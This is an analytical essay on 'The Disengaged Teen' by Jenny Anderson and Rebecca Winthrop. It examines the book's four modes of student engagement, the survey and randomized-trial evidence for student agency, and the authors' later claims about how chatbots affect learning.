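# "The Disengaged Teen" (2025) by Jenny Anderson and Rebecca Winthrop: student agency and generative AI

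## The book and its four modes of engagement

*The Disengaged Teen* (2025), by Jenny Anderson and Rebecca Winthrop, explains why adolescents lose interest in school and what adults can do about it. Anderson and Winthrop wrote it mainly for parents but hoped that teachers and school leaders would use it too. Crown published the book in the United States on January 7, 2025, with the subtitle *Helping Kids Learn Better, Feel Better, and Live Better*, and Vermilion published a British edition the same year. Anderson is a journalist who covered finance and then education for The New York Times before moving to the digital outlet Quartz. Winthrop directs the Center for Universal Education at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and is an adjunct professor at Georgetown University.

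Anderson and Winthrop begin with falling test scores. In many countries, fifteen-year-olds' scores on PISA, an international test of reading, mathematics and science, began falling several years before the COVID-19 pandemic. They think the pandemic and smartphones made matters worse, but they give more weight to an older cause, which is that many young people disengage because they see no point in what they do at school. Parents tend to miss this because they judge by attendance and grades. Winthrop had made the same mistake with her own children. One son had good grades until his school moved online in 2020 and stopped grading, and then he refused to do any work. "If it's not graded, it doesn't count," he told her. Her other son, who has dyslexia and ADHD and had been miserable in class, began making his own lists and schedules and did well.

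### Engagement, motivation and agency

*The Disengaged Teen* uses a term from educational psychology, engagement, for what the first boy lacked. *The Disengagement Gap* (Winthrop, Shoukry and Nitkin, 2025), a Brookings report that accompanied the book, defines student engagement as "what young people do with their motivation." Motivation is the inner wish to do something, and engagement is what students do, feel, think and initiate as a result.

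Researchers had long divided engagement into three dimensions: behavioral, emotional and cognitive. Reeve and Tseng (2011), in *Agency as a fourth aspect of students' engagement during learning activities*, proposed one more, agentic engagement, which they defined as "students' constructive contribution into the flow of the instruction they receive." Their own example of a lesson, in which a teacher asks the class to find the volume of a cylinder, can illustrate all four:

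- Behavioral: the student listens and works at the problem.
- Emotional: she is curious about it, or enjoys it.
- Cognitive: she connects the formula with something she already knows, or makes up an example of her own to check that she understands.
- Agentic: she asks the teacher for a harder problem, or for one about something she cares about.

In the first three dimensions, the student reacts to a lesson someone else designed, while in the fourth, agentic engagement, she tries to change the lesson. Some researchers would fold agentic engagement into behavioral or cognitive engagement rather than treat it as a separate dimension, as Winthrop and colleagues acknowledge in a note.

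Agency is broader than agentic engagement. In Thomas's *Coaching kids to be better learners*, a Brookings interview, Winthrop defines it as the ability to set meaningful goals and marshal resources to meet them, including by asking other people for help. A teenager can use agency anywhere, even against a teacher, whereas agentic engagement is a kind of behavior that has to improve learning. In *Giving Kids Some Autonomy Has Surprising Results* (2025), an essay for The New York Times, Anderson and Winthrop describe adults who require children to pursue some goals of their own, check their progress and correct them when they fall short, so by agency they don't mean that children should do as they like.

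Much of this work draws on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci set out in a 1985 book. They argued that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (a sense that one's actions are one's own), competence (a sense of being effective) and relatedness (a sense of connection to others). According to Patall's *Agentic Engagement* (2024), the fourth dimension fits this theory because a student who speaks up about her interests is acting to meet her own needs rather than waiting for a teacher to guess them.

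### The grid and what the authors advise

Anderson and Winthrop place four "modes" on a grid with engagement along the bottom and agency up the side. Passenger mode is low on both. Achiever mode combines high engagement with little agency, Resister mode combines agency with disengagement, and Explorer mode is high on both. Winthrop and colleagues also describe each mode by its dimensions:

| Mode | Behavioral | Cognitive | Emotional | Initiative |
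|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | At a minimum | No | No | Little |
| Achiever | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Little |
| Resister | No | No | No | Yes, but directed away from learning |
| Explorer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, and constructive |

A student in Passenger mode turns up, does the bare minimum and says that school is boring. Because some of these students get good marks, adults may not notice that they aren't building the study habits they will need when the work gets harder. In slides for a College Board event, Anderson and Winthrop (2026) list different causes: work that is far too easy or too hard, a lack of relevance, and neurodivergence. *How to Help Your Disengaged Teen Succeed*, their own summary of the book, advises parents to stop nagging, which takes autonomy away from a child who needs more of it, and to let the child follow an interest even if it wouldn't impress any college.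 A chronic procrastinator may also need to be taught how to plan and study.

Achiever mode is harder to see as a problem. These students study for hours, get top marks and want to know exactly what the teacher expects, and their teachers love them for it. Anderson and Winthrop consider them fragile. Constant praise makes them wary of anything they might fail at, and they can finish school exhausted and with little idea of what matters to them. Anderson and Winthrop recommend small risks, such as taking a class that interests the student over one with an easy A, along with more sleep and reassurance that students matter apart from their results. They advise parents to tolerate some discomfort, since a child who is relatively uncomfortable is probably learning, but to step in when a child is panicking.

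Students in Resister mode refuse homework, derail lessons, feign illness and skip classes. Adults notice this behavior but, according to Anderson and Winthrop, overlook the feeling of inadequacy or invisibility underneath. Winthrop warns in T4 Education's *Solving the crisis in student disengagement* that students who get stuck in this mode can come to believe that they are not capable, fall behind and eventually leave school. Adults first need to find out why the child is resisting, since the reason may be bullying, mental illness or too much work. They can then point out the child's strengths and help the child imagine a future self and plan how to get there. *AI Can't Fix Student Engagement*, a 2026 essay by Anderson and Winthrop for the newsletter After Babel, adds that students in Resister mode can reach Explorer mode faster than the others because they already have agency, but it contains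 no data on how long such changes take.

Students in Explorer mode ask questions, propose their own ideas and keep going when something is difficult. The only drawback Anderson and Winthrop mention is that a child's constant questions can be very annoying. They worry that schools offer few chances to explore. They encourage parents to let their children see them learning something new. They also encourage schools to stop barring students with poor grades from sports and clubs, which may be the only places where those students explore.

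*The Disengaged Teen* describes Explorer mode in two ways. On the grid, it means only high engagement and high agency. In the text, Explorers also achieve, recover from setbacks and find meaning in hard work. If success is part of the description, the claim that Explorers do well is partly true by definition. Evidence for it has to come from studies that measure agency and results separately.

### Kia's move from Passenger to Explorer

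The opening chapter's longest example is Kia, a girl from Hunter, North Dakota, a town of fewer than four hundred people. She was ahead of her class in kindergarten, and as a young child she read constantly and played several instruments. In fifth grade the homework increased, much of it repetitive, and she began to lose interest. At twelve she was diagnosed with ADHD, which explained some of her trouble but didn't make her more willing to work. At thirteen she got a phone, which took up most of her time. When the pandemic sent her home to learn online, she did nothing. She nearly failed ninth grade and felt ashamed, especially in front of her father, Lee, who had left college and worked at the local grain factory.

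In tenth grade a teacher noticed that Kia had strong opinions about how futile school was, and suggested she join a student panel that would address the Fargo school board. She remembers thinking, "Hold on, maybe I have a say." At the meeting she first tried to sound official, then told the board plainly that school felt irrelevant and that nobody can force children to learn. Lee, meanwhile, had kept talking with her for hours and taking her questions seriously. When her school later introduced "studios," in which students design their own projects, she made a podcast about mythology and an escape room about presidential assassinations. By the time she took dry lecture courses in college, she knew how to teach herself and did well in them, according to After Babel.

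Kia's story shows what Anderson and Winthrop mean by a change of mode. It cannot show what mattered most in that change, since the panel, the studios, her father's patience and her own growing up all overlap. It also shows how blurred the boundaries between modes are. The book places Kia "squarely in Passenger mode," yet Winthrop and colleagues describe students in that mode as attending class, doing homework and following instructions. Kia stopped doing homework, and one of her teachers recalls that she would refuse when staff told her to write something down. At her lowest point she fits the description of Resister mode at least as well.

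### Where the definitions strain

A bored student with straight As is in Passenger mode if the marks come without effort or interest. Anderson and Winthrop describe Passengers who rush their homework, barely study and still get top grades. A student in Achiever mode may have an identical report card, but she has worked and thought hard for it. The two modes can be hard to tell apart from outside. Winthrop's older son had "sailed through school," which suggests a Passenger, and was "engaged in collecting gold stars," which suggests an Achiever. His grades fit both modes, and Winthrop saw that he had little interest in the learning itself only after the grades were removed.

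Resister mode raises a deeper problem of definition. In Moon's *Q&A*, an interview for the policy center FutureEd, Anderson says that students in this mode are "agentically engaged," though often in very unconstructive ways. By Reeve and Tseng's definition that is a contradiction, because they confined the term to students who engage with the lesson and contrasted it with evading or rejecting the lesson. Winthrop and colleagues write more carefully that Resisters take initiative, but not constructively. Their reading is better, and it means the grid's vertical axis has to measure initiative in general, because agentic engagement in the strict sense would put Resister mode at the bottom. Research on the benefits of agentic engagement therefore provides little evidence about whether a defiant student's agency is an asset.

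However, complaining alone does not make a student a Resister. Reeve and Tseng's five-statement questionnaire for agentic engagement includes "I tell the teacher what I like and what I don't like." Kia's speech in Fargo was entirely a complaint, and it was constructive. A review from the Klingenstein Center's *Designing for Meaning* notes that Resister behavior can overlap with elements of Explorer mode.

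A student can be in different modes in different settings. In *Why All Kids Need More Time in Explorer Mode*, Anderson and Winthrop describe Tevin (a pseudonym), a boy in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, who was in Resister mode at school and Explorer mode outside it. He skipped classes, shouted at teachers and was suspended several times, while at home he taught himself computer-aided design and spent his weekends drawing buildings. His attitude to school changed almost at once when he moved to a program that let him spend half of each day on projects for local organizations, starting with the design of a meeting space. Winthrop and colleagues say less dramatic versions are common, such as students who coast through academic classes but are engaged in their electives.

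Anderson and Winthrop describe modes rather than types of child because they see behavior as depending on the class, the teacher and the other students. A label for the whole child will therefore be wrong for part of the day. A child called the "lazy kid" for being in Passenger mode, or the "problem kid" for being in Resister mode, may also start to believe it. Modes other than Explorer can be useful too. Anderson told T4 Education that a student facing exams may need Achiever mode, and that a little Passenger mode can help one who feels overwhelmed.

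Anderson and Winthrop do not always keep to their own rule against treating the modes as types of student. They write about "Explorers" and "Achievers," and they report that close to half of middle and high school students "primarily operate in Passenger mode," which makes sense only if students have a usual mode. A student can plausibly have a usual mode and still vary from day to day, but a usual mode is closer to a type than their warnings suggest.

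### How the authors arrived at four

Winthrop and colleagues explain their method in an annex. They reviewed the literature on engagement and motivation and interviewed more than 50 specialists. They then spoke with over 30 educators, almost 100 young people from England and 15 American states, and over 30 parents and other caregivers. They found the young people by snowball sampling, in which early participants lead researchers to later ones. About 40 percent of the young people gave individual interviews and the rest took part in focus groups. Midway through, the researchers drafted a provisional set of modes and asked the remaining participants what they thought of it.

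Anderson and Winthrop also drew on a continuum by Amy Berry, a researcher at the Australian Council for Educational Research. Berry interviewed 15 upper-primary teachers and found six forms of engagement and disengagement in their descriptions. *Reimagining student engagement as a continuum of learning behaviors* (Berry, 2022) orders these from disrupting through avoiding and withdrawing to participating, investing and driving, with the most active forms at the two ends. Berry told Teacher magazine that she started with teachers because she had yet to hear one talk about behavioral, emotional or cognitive engagement. Anderson and Winthrop wanted words that parents could use as well.

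Berry's scale clearly resembles the grid. Disrupting and avoiding look like Resister mode, and driving looks like Explorer mode. Passenger mode matches less neatly because it seems to include both withdrawing, which Berry counts as disengagement, and participating, which she counts as engagement. Achiever mode has no obvious counterpart, because the scale tracks how active students are in their learning, and a student can be very active for the sake of a grade.

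Interviews of this kind are a good way to build a vocabulary. If parents, teachers and teenagers recognize the four descriptions and can use them to discuss what is going wrong, the framework achieves much of what Anderson and Winthrop wanted. The method cannot establish that there are exactly four modes, because snowball samples do not represent students in general, and people who comment on a draft with four categories are more likely to improve the wording than to find a fifth.

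Researchers usually identify engagement groups by measuring engagement in a large sample and sorting the students statistically, but the number of groups they find varies. In *School engagement profiles in Chilean secondary students*, a cluster analysis of 527 students from disadvantaged schools produced three profiles: high, medium and low. In *Not all engaged students are alike*, which examined engagement and burnout together among elementary students, five profiles fit best. The Chilean result is harder to reconcile with the grid because it suggests that students are more or less engaged on every dimension, with no separate group that works hard and feels little. But the Chilean researchers left out agentic engagement, which Anderson and Winthrop use to tell an Explorer from an Achiever.

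## The argument for student agency and its evidence

Winthrop (2025), in *Testimony of Rebecca Winthrop, PhD*, put the case for student agency to a US Senate committee in September 2025. She told the senators that disengagement contributes to absenteeism, low test scores and poor adolescent mental health, and that students need more chances to learn in Explorer mode. The argument has five steps:

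1. Many students are disengaged from school.
2. Students who are more engaged learn more and feel better.
3. Schools give students little say in their learning.
4. Students who get more say become more engaged.
5. Schools and parents should therefore give them more say.

The best evidence is for step 4, because researchers have tested it in randomized trials, although what they tested is narrower than "more say."

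### How many students are disengaged

Most of the figures come from a survey of students' experiences run by Transcend, a nonprofit that helps schools redesign themselves. Winthrop and colleagues, two of whom work for Transcend, analyzed 66,662 responses from students in grades 3 to 12, collected between October 2021 and March 2024. They weighted the responses to match national public school averages for grade, gender, family income and race, but weighting cannot correct for other differences between schools that used the survey and those that did not.

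Students rated 30 statements about their school on a five-point scale, where 5 usually meant "strongly agree." Winthrop and colleagues sorted the students by their average score and named each group after the mode that such experiences would probably encourage:

| Average score | Experiences likely to support | Grades 3–5 | Grades 6–8 | Grades 9–12 | All grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2.5 | Resister mode | 4% | 13% | 16% | 12% |
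| 2.6–3.5 | Passenger mode | 29% | 49% | 50% | 43–44% |
| 3.6–4.4 | Achiever mode | 53% | 34% | 30% | 38% |
| 4.5 and up | Explorer mode | 14% | 4% | 4% | 7% |

Gender and family income made little difference, but location mattered more. Eleven percent of suburban students reported Explorer mode experiences, compared with 6 percent of urban students and 5 percent of rural students.

The answers to single questions are easier to interpret. Among third graders, 74 percent said they love school most of the time, but only 26 percent of tenth graders did. The share who said they learn a lot fell from 86 to 44 percent. The two grades were different children surveyed over the same period, so part of the drop could come from younger children answering more positively. The pattern does have some outside support. Lee Jenkins, an education consultant, asked 3,000 teachers what share of their students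 loved school, and Winthrop and colleagues found that the teachers' estimates closely matched their own data.

### What the survey measured

The survey covers experiences that influence engagement, not engagement itself, as Winthrop and colleagues acknowledge. Transcend asked students whether they feel they belong, can catch up if they fall behind and get to learn things that interest them, whereas a direct measure would cover whether they finish their assignments or ask questions in class. One can reasonably infer that a student who says yes to Transcend's questions is probably engaged, but only by assuming that support and choice raise engagement. Step 4 is supposed to establish that assumption, so the survey cannot also be evidence for it.

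Sorting students by a single average also replaces the book's grid with a ranking. On the grid, a student in Resister mode has more agency than one in Achiever mode, but in the survey, Resisters are the students with the worst overall experiences, followed by Passengers, Achievers and Explorers as experiences improve.

Only four of the 30 statements concern self-direction, so they have little effect on the average. Suppose the score is a plain mean and a student answers 2 ("disagree") on those four and 5 on the other 26. Her average is (4 × 2 + 26 × 5) ÷ 30 = 4.6, so she counts as having Explorer mode experiences even though she says she has no choice in how she works and no say in what happens to her. A student who answers 5 on the four self-direction statements and 3 on the rest averages about 3.3 and falls into the Passenger group.

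The cut-off of 4.5 also helps explain why the Explorer group is so small. A student who agrees with every statement, including the ones about choice, averages 4.0 and counts as having Achiever mode experiences. To reach 4.5, she has to strongly agree with at least half of the statements. Winthrop and colleagues explain that almost nobody strongly agrees with everything, which is a reason to set the cut-off below 5, but not a reason to choose 4.5 in particular. The 4 percent figure for middle and high school is best read as the share of students who are very positive about nearly everything at school.

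*The Disengagement Gap* mostly uses careful wording, such as "experiences that likely support Explorer mode." Anderson and Winthrop are less careful elsewhere. Their claim that close to half of middle and high school students "primarily operate in Passenger mode" resembles the survey's 49 and 50 percent, but those figures describe students' opinions of their schools rather than their behavior. Winthrop told the senators that she had not found large differences in "engagement levels" by race, income or gender, although the survey had not measured those levels.

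### What parents think

Between August 2023 and March 2024, the survey company Qualtrics asked 1,895 parents a similar set of questions. Parents were much more positive than students, especially about older children. In tenth grade, 65 percent of parents thought their child loved school, while 26 percent of students said they did. In third grade, the gap was 11 percentage points.

The parents surveyed were not the parents of the students surveyed, so the results cannot show that any particular parent was wrong. Some of the questions also differed. Students responded to "I love school" and parents to "my child loves their school," and a teenager might love her school for her friends while disliking the lessons. Winthrop and colleagues also report that 29 percent of tenth graders say they get to learn things they are interested in, while 71 percent of parents think so, but the statement parents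 responded to was about whether the child is interested in what the school teaches. The item on developing one's own ideas is a fairer comparison because its wording was nearly the same for both groups. The gap on that item was still 36 points (33 percent of tenth graders against 69 percent of parents), so differences in wording are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

To show that many students are disengaged, Winthrop also cited the US Census Bureau's Survey of Income and Program Participation, which asks parents about their children and finds that only about one in three students are highly engaged. If parents are as optimistic as Winthrop and her colleagues believe, the true share may be lower than a third, but the survey doesn't measure how much lower.

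Together, the surveys are good evidence that many American teenagers find school unrewarding, but they don't establish what percentage are disengaged or how many are in each mode.

### Whether engagement improves learning and wellbeing

According to Winthrop, three decades of research show that when engagement goes up, so do attendance, grades and graduation rates, while drug use, depression and suicidal thoughts go down. She cited two research handbooks but gave no effect sizes.

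It is hard to tell cause from effect in such associations. A depressed student may stop taking part in class, and a student who gets good grades may enjoy school more because of them. The link with attendance is also partly true by definition, since researchers count attendance as a form of behavioral engagement. Research on motivation has a similar weakness. The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, noted that a meta-analysis of students' needs for competence, belonging and autonomy relied on questionnaires rather than experiments with control groups. The underlying studies relate some self-reported feelings to others and, eventually, to achievement.

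Engagement almost certainly matters to some degree, because a student who does no work will learn little. It is much less clear how much a school would gain by raising engagement. Motivation also cannot remove every obstacle. Winthrop and colleagues cite the education scholar Pedro Noguera's account of a determined, high-achieving student who could not get financial aid for college because he was in the country illegally. Other students leave school to earn money or look after relatives.

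### How much say students have

The survey is more useful here because students answered questions about choice and voice directly, and no averaging is needed. Winthrop and colleagues found that 30 percent of middle and high school students agreed that they have a say about what happens to them at school, 36 percent said they get to develop their own ideas, and 44 percent said adults respect their ideas and suggestions. By comparison, 58 percent said they could catch up if they fell behind. These answers are better evidence that schools give students little say than the 4 percent figure for Explorer mode, although they also make the situation look less extreme.

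The survey does not show how much say students should have. Winthrop pointed the senators to Finland, where seven-year-olds walk and cycle alone, and to Japan, where students clean their own schools. These examples show that a country can trust children with considerable freedom or responsibility and still have a high-performing school system, but not that doing so improves results. Neither example involves giving students a choice in what or how they study.

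### The trials of autonomy-supportive teaching

Winthrop and colleagues base their claim that giving students more say raises engagement on the work of Johnmarshall Reeve, who developed the idea of agentic engagement. They report that Reeve and his colleagues carried out research across 18 countries and 35 randomized trials, and they cite *Supporting Students' Motivation*, a 2022 book by Reeve, Richard Ryan and others. An earlier review, *Autonomy-supportive teaching* (Reeve and Cheon, 2021), probably covers much the same work. It lists 38 experiments from 17 countries in which one group of teachers received training and a control group did not. Reeve and Cheon describe all 38 as randomized, but their table labels three as quasi-experimental.

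The training usually took about eight hours over three sessions. Teachers learned about the approach, practiced it and then discussed how it had gone. They learned seven practices:

- taking the students' perspective, for instance by asking for comments on a lesson before the class leaves;
- inviting students to pursue their own interests;
- presenting activities in ways that satisfy students' needs, mainly by offering choices;
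- explaining why a task is worth doing;
- accepting students' complaints as legitimate;
- saying "you might want to" instead of "you must";
- being patient while students work at their own pace.

The researchers first checked whether the teaching had changed. Students noticed more support for their autonomy in 35 of the 37 experiments that collected their ratings, and trained observers noticed it in all 21 that used observers. The effects were often very large, ranging in the students' ratings from 0.15 to 2.92 on Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Reeve and Cheon count anything above 0.5 as large. These effect sizes apply only to the change in teaching, because the review records only whether student outcomes rose or fell, not by how much.

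Students of trained teachers commonly reported more motivation and engagement, and in several experiments they behaved better toward one another. In one trial, with 33 Korean teachers and 1,422 students, agentic engagement also increased. This is the most direct evidence that a change in teaching can lead students to take more initiative.

The evidence is weaker for ordinary academic lessons. Of the 38 experiments, 28 involved physical education teachers and 16 took place in South Korea. Reeve or Cheon co-wrote at least 17 of the studies, so independent replication matters. One of the few trials in American high schools, with 20 teachers and 480 students, did find that engagement rose after teachers received one hour of training and some follow-up. There is even less evidence on grades and test scores. Reeve and Cheon cite four publications for gains in academic achievement. Three are about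 physical education classes, and the outcomes the review lists for them are students' own sense of their skill and the grades they expected. The fourth reports research from the 1970s in which American seventh- and eighth-grade teachers received 40 hours of training.

Studies outside physical education also find effects on motivation. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of self-determination-theory-based interventions* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 31 studies, excluding physical education. In studies with a comparison group, students' sense of autonomy rose by 1.14 standard deviations and their intrinsic motivation by 0.58. In studies that only compared students before and after, autonomy rose by only 0.19. The programs ranged from a 30-minute exercise to three years of work with teachers. The review did not pool results for achievement.

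Correlational research suggests that any link between autonomy support and achievement is small. Patzak and Zhang (2025), in *Blending Teacher Autonomy Support and Provision of Structure in the Classroom*, reviewed 94 studies of how teachers support autonomy and provide structure. A German summary, Clearing House Unterricht's *Autonomie fördern UND Struktur geben* (2025), gives a correlation of 0.21 between autonomy support and engagement but only 0.08 with achievement. A correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in achievement. Even the engagement figure may be too high, because most of the studies relied on students' reports about their teachers, and a student who likes a teacher may rate both the teaching and her own effort generously.

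Anderson and Winthrop's conclusions also go beyond what the trials tested. Only some of the seven practices give students more say. A teacher can explain an assignment, listen to complaints and wait patiently without letting students decide anything. The trials tested the practices as a package, and Reeve and Cheon think students respond to the teacher's whole style rather than to separate acts. They add that choice helps only when it is meaningful and students feel competent and informed enough to choose.

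Winthrop made a stronger claim in the Senate, saying that across the 35 trials, students who are "agentically engaged," which she equated with Explorer mode, do better academically and behave better. But the researchers assigned training to teachers, and they could not have assigned students to be agentically engaged. The trials can therefore show how the training affects a class, but not that taking more initiative caused students to do better.

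### What schools should do

The best-supported recommendation is to train teachers to give students more agency within normal lessons. Winthrop and colleagues suggest letting students choose between homework options or essay topics, explaining the reason for an assignment, and asking at the start of a lesson what students are most curious about. These practices don't require a new curriculum, and the training is short. Two follow-up studies found that teachers were still teaching this way a year or more later. A school that adopts these practices can reasonably expect more motivated students, but it should not count on higher test scores.

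The research also supports Anderson and Winthrop's view that adults should stay involved. Reeve and Cheon describe two trials in which students benefited more from autonomy support when teachers combined it with structure, such as clear expectations and feedback, than from autonomy support alone. They warn that students tend to become less motivated when left to work everything out for themselves.

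The trials did not test the advice to stop barring students with poor grades from sports and clubs. Winthrop and colleagues support it by noting that 66 percent of straight-A students play sports outside school, compared with 40 percent of students who get mainly Cs and Ds. School rules could explain that gap, but so could family income or sports helping students do well. The advice is sensible and the change would cost little, but nobody has shown how much difference it would make.

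Winthrop proposed that schools require good attendance and behavior, rather than good grades, for students to take part in an activity. This would help students in Passenger mode who have poor grades, but it would still exclude many in Resister mode, who may need the activity most.

Winthrop and her colleagues also want schools to survey students regularly, share the results with parents and redesign themselves around opportunities to explore. Schools would at least learn what their students think, and Winthrop and her colleagues sensibly advise against using the surveys for high-stakes accountability. The trials offer little guidance on redesigning a whole school, since they changed only how individual teachers taught. Winthrop also praised California's community schools, where an evaluation found that chronic absenteeism fell by 30 percent relative to a comparison group. Community schools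 bring in health care, family services and local employers as well as new kinds of learning, so the result cannot be credited to student agency.

Evidence for the advice to parents is also limited. Reeve's trials trained teachers, and parents have a different kind of authority and no class to manage. Wang and colleagues include a few programs that involved parents, among them a six-week randomized trial with 57 participants whose children were about ten years old. Teenagers plausibly respond to explanations and choices at home as they do at school, but the teacher trials cannot establish this.

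## What the authors say chatbots do to students

The introduction to *The Disengaged Teen* contains little about AI, and most of it concerns the future rather than homework. Anderson and Winthrop write that nobody knows how generative AI will change jobs and society, so children need to become "good at learning," a phrase they take from Rose Luckin, a British professor and AI expert. They also suggest that teenagers wonder why they still have to learn the Pythagorean theorem when they see technology write novels and give advice on heartbreak. They promise parents resources at the end of the book to help children use technology to explore rather than to distract themselves.

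Anderson and Winthrop have argued that chatbots weaken students' ability or desire to learn. The introduction doesn't make this claim; it comes from later statements, most of them by Winthrop alone.

### How their position changed

In WBUR's *How to redesign schools for the AI age*, a radio discussion from September 2025, Winthrop saw "a narrow path" by which AI could really change education policy. If AI can reproduce knowledge on demand, there is less point in ranking students by how well they reproduce it, and schools might ask them to apply knowledge to real problems instead. She also praised a California district's thoughtful use of an AI tutor that answers students' questions with questions. But she said other paths could be "disastrous" for children's thinking, wellbeing and social skills. She pointed out that most children use AI outside school, where no teacher has planned the activity.

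By January 2026 she had taken a firmer view. *A new direction for students in an AI world*, a Brookings report she wrote with Mary Burns and three other colleagues, concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits." It still said the outcome depends on how people use AI, and recommended tools that "teach, not tell."

Anderson and Winthrop connected this conclusion to their book in a 2026 essay for After Babel. They wrote that current AI use, especially open-ended conversation with chatbots and AI "friends," undermines students' cognitive development, motivation and engagement. In June 2026, Winthrop said in PBS's *AI in the Classroom*, an interview for *Amanpour and Company*, that she was "incredibly worried about making kids into a lot more passengers."

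Anderson and Winthrop therefore shifted their emphasis from preparing children for a world with AI to protecting them from some uses of it, and gave less prominence to the hope that AI would force schools to change. They still argued that students were disengaged long before ChatGPT and that adults should give them more agency.

### The claim for each mode

According to After Babel, a student in Passenger mode uses AI to finish homework faster and get back to her friends. For a student in Achiever mode, who cares more about the grade than the learning, chatbots make it easier to get through a pile of work. Anderson and Winthrop add that many of these students were already cheating.

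Anderson and Winthrop present Explorer mode mainly as preparation for a world with AI, but Winthrop has also described AI as a tool for exploring. She told PBS that a young person with a great idea for a film could use AI to make it.

Anderson and Winthrop make no specific claim about Resister mode, but chatbots could affect students in that mode too. A student who used to hand in nothing can now hand in a chatbot's essay. She would seem to her teacher to have moved from Resister to Passenger mode, though she has learned no more than before.

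The argument behind these claims has four steps, the third of which Anderson and Winthrop mostly leave unstated:

1. Students build skills through effort, which includes making mistakes.
2. Chatbots let students finish schoolwork without that effort.
3. Many students will use chatbots this way, especially if they see no point in the work.
4. More students will therefore coast, and their agency will weaken.

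The book's account of disengagement helps most with step 3. A student has a reason to do the work herself if she is curious about the subject, but not if she only wants to be finished.

Step 1 is true of much schoolwork. Winthrop compares critical thinking to riding a bike, which nobody can practice for a child. But After Babel goes too far in calling the friction of learning "the whole point." Effort helps a student learn only when it goes into what she is trying to learn. A student with dyslexia, for example, doesn't learn more history because she struggles to read the chapter.

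Step 4 claims that students who let chatbots do their work are coasting and that their agency weakens. The claim about coasting is much easier to support, because these students are doing the minimum, which is what Passenger mode means. It is less obvious that their agency weakens. A student who has a chatbot complete a dull worksheet so that she can practice the guitar is arguably using agency in Winthrop's sense, since she is pursuing a goal of her own. Her agency would weaken if she began to outsource things she cared about, or if she never learned the skills she needed for her own goals. Both are plausible, but they need separate evidence.

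### Narrow and wide AI use

Winthrop told PBS that "narrow" use of AI, in which a teacher, tutor or student uses a tool for a very specific purpose, can be good for learning. Her examples include software that saves teachers time on administrative work and a synthetic copy of a child's own voice for children with aphasia, a disorder that impairs communication. "Wide" use means using general-purpose chatbots and AI companions, which companies did not design for learning or for children. She worries most about long exchanges, such as a student going back and forth with a chatbot over a college application essay.

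The distinction is useful for a school deciding what to buy, but less useful for judging what a student is doing, because it combines the type of tool with the way she uses it. A student who asks ChatGPT to explain one step of a proof is using a wide tool for a narrow purpose. A specialized math program is a narrow tool, but it could teach her nothing if it gave her every answer.

Winthrop's film example has the same difficulty. The project is open-ended and the student might use a general creative tool, but Winthrop approves because the student uses the technology to carry out her own ideas. Winthrop seems to judge a use of AI by who does the thinking. By that standard, the student is in Explorer mode if she decides what the film is about, judges what the AI produces and changes what doesn't work. But the student will not learn much about camerawork or editing, so the same project would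 be a poor assignment for a film class.

A parent cannot tell whether AI is harming an Achiever just from knowing that she uses it to get a grade. If she has a chatbot write her essay, she has stopped thinking hard about it and slipped into Passenger mode, even if her marks stay the same. If she asks it to quiz her before an exam, she is still working for the grade but is probably learning.

Some students refuse to use AI on principle. Winthrop said that many children dislike AI and that the share is growing. Refusing can be an exercise of agency, and it leaves the effort to the student, but it doesn't make her engaged. She may still rush her homework or copy it from a friend. If she declines an assignment that requires AI, she may look like a Resister, whereas proposing another way to do it would be constructive. Students who disapprove of AI don't always refuse to use it. The PBS interviewer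 cited a RAND survey in which 62 percent of students said they used AI for homework, while 67 percent believed AI could harm their critical thinking.

### What the Brookings report can establish

The Brookings report was a "premortem," an attempt to anticipate problems before habits become fixed. Burns, Winthrop and colleagues count 505 participants from 50 countries. They interviewed students, parents and educators, held focus groups with 71 experts and consulted 232 other stakeholders. They also reviewed more than 400 articles and studies and ran Delphi panels with 21 education leaders and AI specialists. In a Delphi panel, experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the group thinks.

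This is a good way to collect concerns that researchers might otherwise miss, but it cannot show how common a problem is or whether AI caused it. The research questions also leaned toward harm. They covered what risks AI poses, how to mitigate them and how to harness its benefits, but not whether the risks or the benefits are larger. Brookings concluded that the risks outweigh the benefits largely because the risks differ in kind, in that they undermine children's basic development and so may prevent children from enjoying the benefits at all. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is a judgment about what matters most rather than a measurement.

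William Penuel, an education professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, made a related criticism in *NEPC Review* (Penuel, 2026). He praised the report's breadth but objected that it does not systematically weigh its evidence or make clear who should carry out its 12 recommendations. The first objection matters more here, because a teacher's impression that students have stopped thinking and a randomized trial that measures their learning should not count equally.

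In slides about the report, Burns and colleagues list "Expanding passenger mode" among the risks to cognitive development. They say the benefits appear to be associated with narrow use and the risks with wide use.

Winthrop has also overstated a survey result. The slides cite a survey by Common Sense Media, a children's media nonprofit, in which one in three American teenagers liked talking to an AI friend as much as or more than talking to a human. On PBS, the interviewer and Winthrop both described these teenagers as preferring the AI, but some had said only that they liked both equally.

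### College essays and the "eight times" figure

Winthrop's claims about creativity rest on stronger research. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The team included Georgetown University neuroscientist Adam Green. The later essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas, both within each essay and across essays. Raters still judged them more creative, apparently because of the richer vocabulary.

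Other things changed over those years too. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, which may have changed what applicants chose to write about. This matters because the trend was strongest among minority applicants. But Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, which showed that using AI produces this combination of varied words and similar ideas, so AI probably explains at least part of the change.

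Winthrop told PBS that people have "eight times more creative ideas than AI" when they write essays about something meaningful to them. She is more careful in *What 370,000 College Essays Tell Us About A.I.'s Effects on Creativity*, a guest essay for The New York Times. There she attributes the figure to a separate study by Green's team and says that human-written essays offered "up to" eight times more new ideas than AI-written ones.

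The separate study is probably Moon, Green and Kushlev's *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, which analyzed 2,200 college admissions essays. They measured how quickly the range of ideas grows as essays are added to a collection. A ratio based on this measure describes a collection of essays and doesn't mean that each student has eight times as many ideas as a chatbot. It also compares human writing with AI writing, so it doesn't show how much creativity a student loses by brainstorming with AI.

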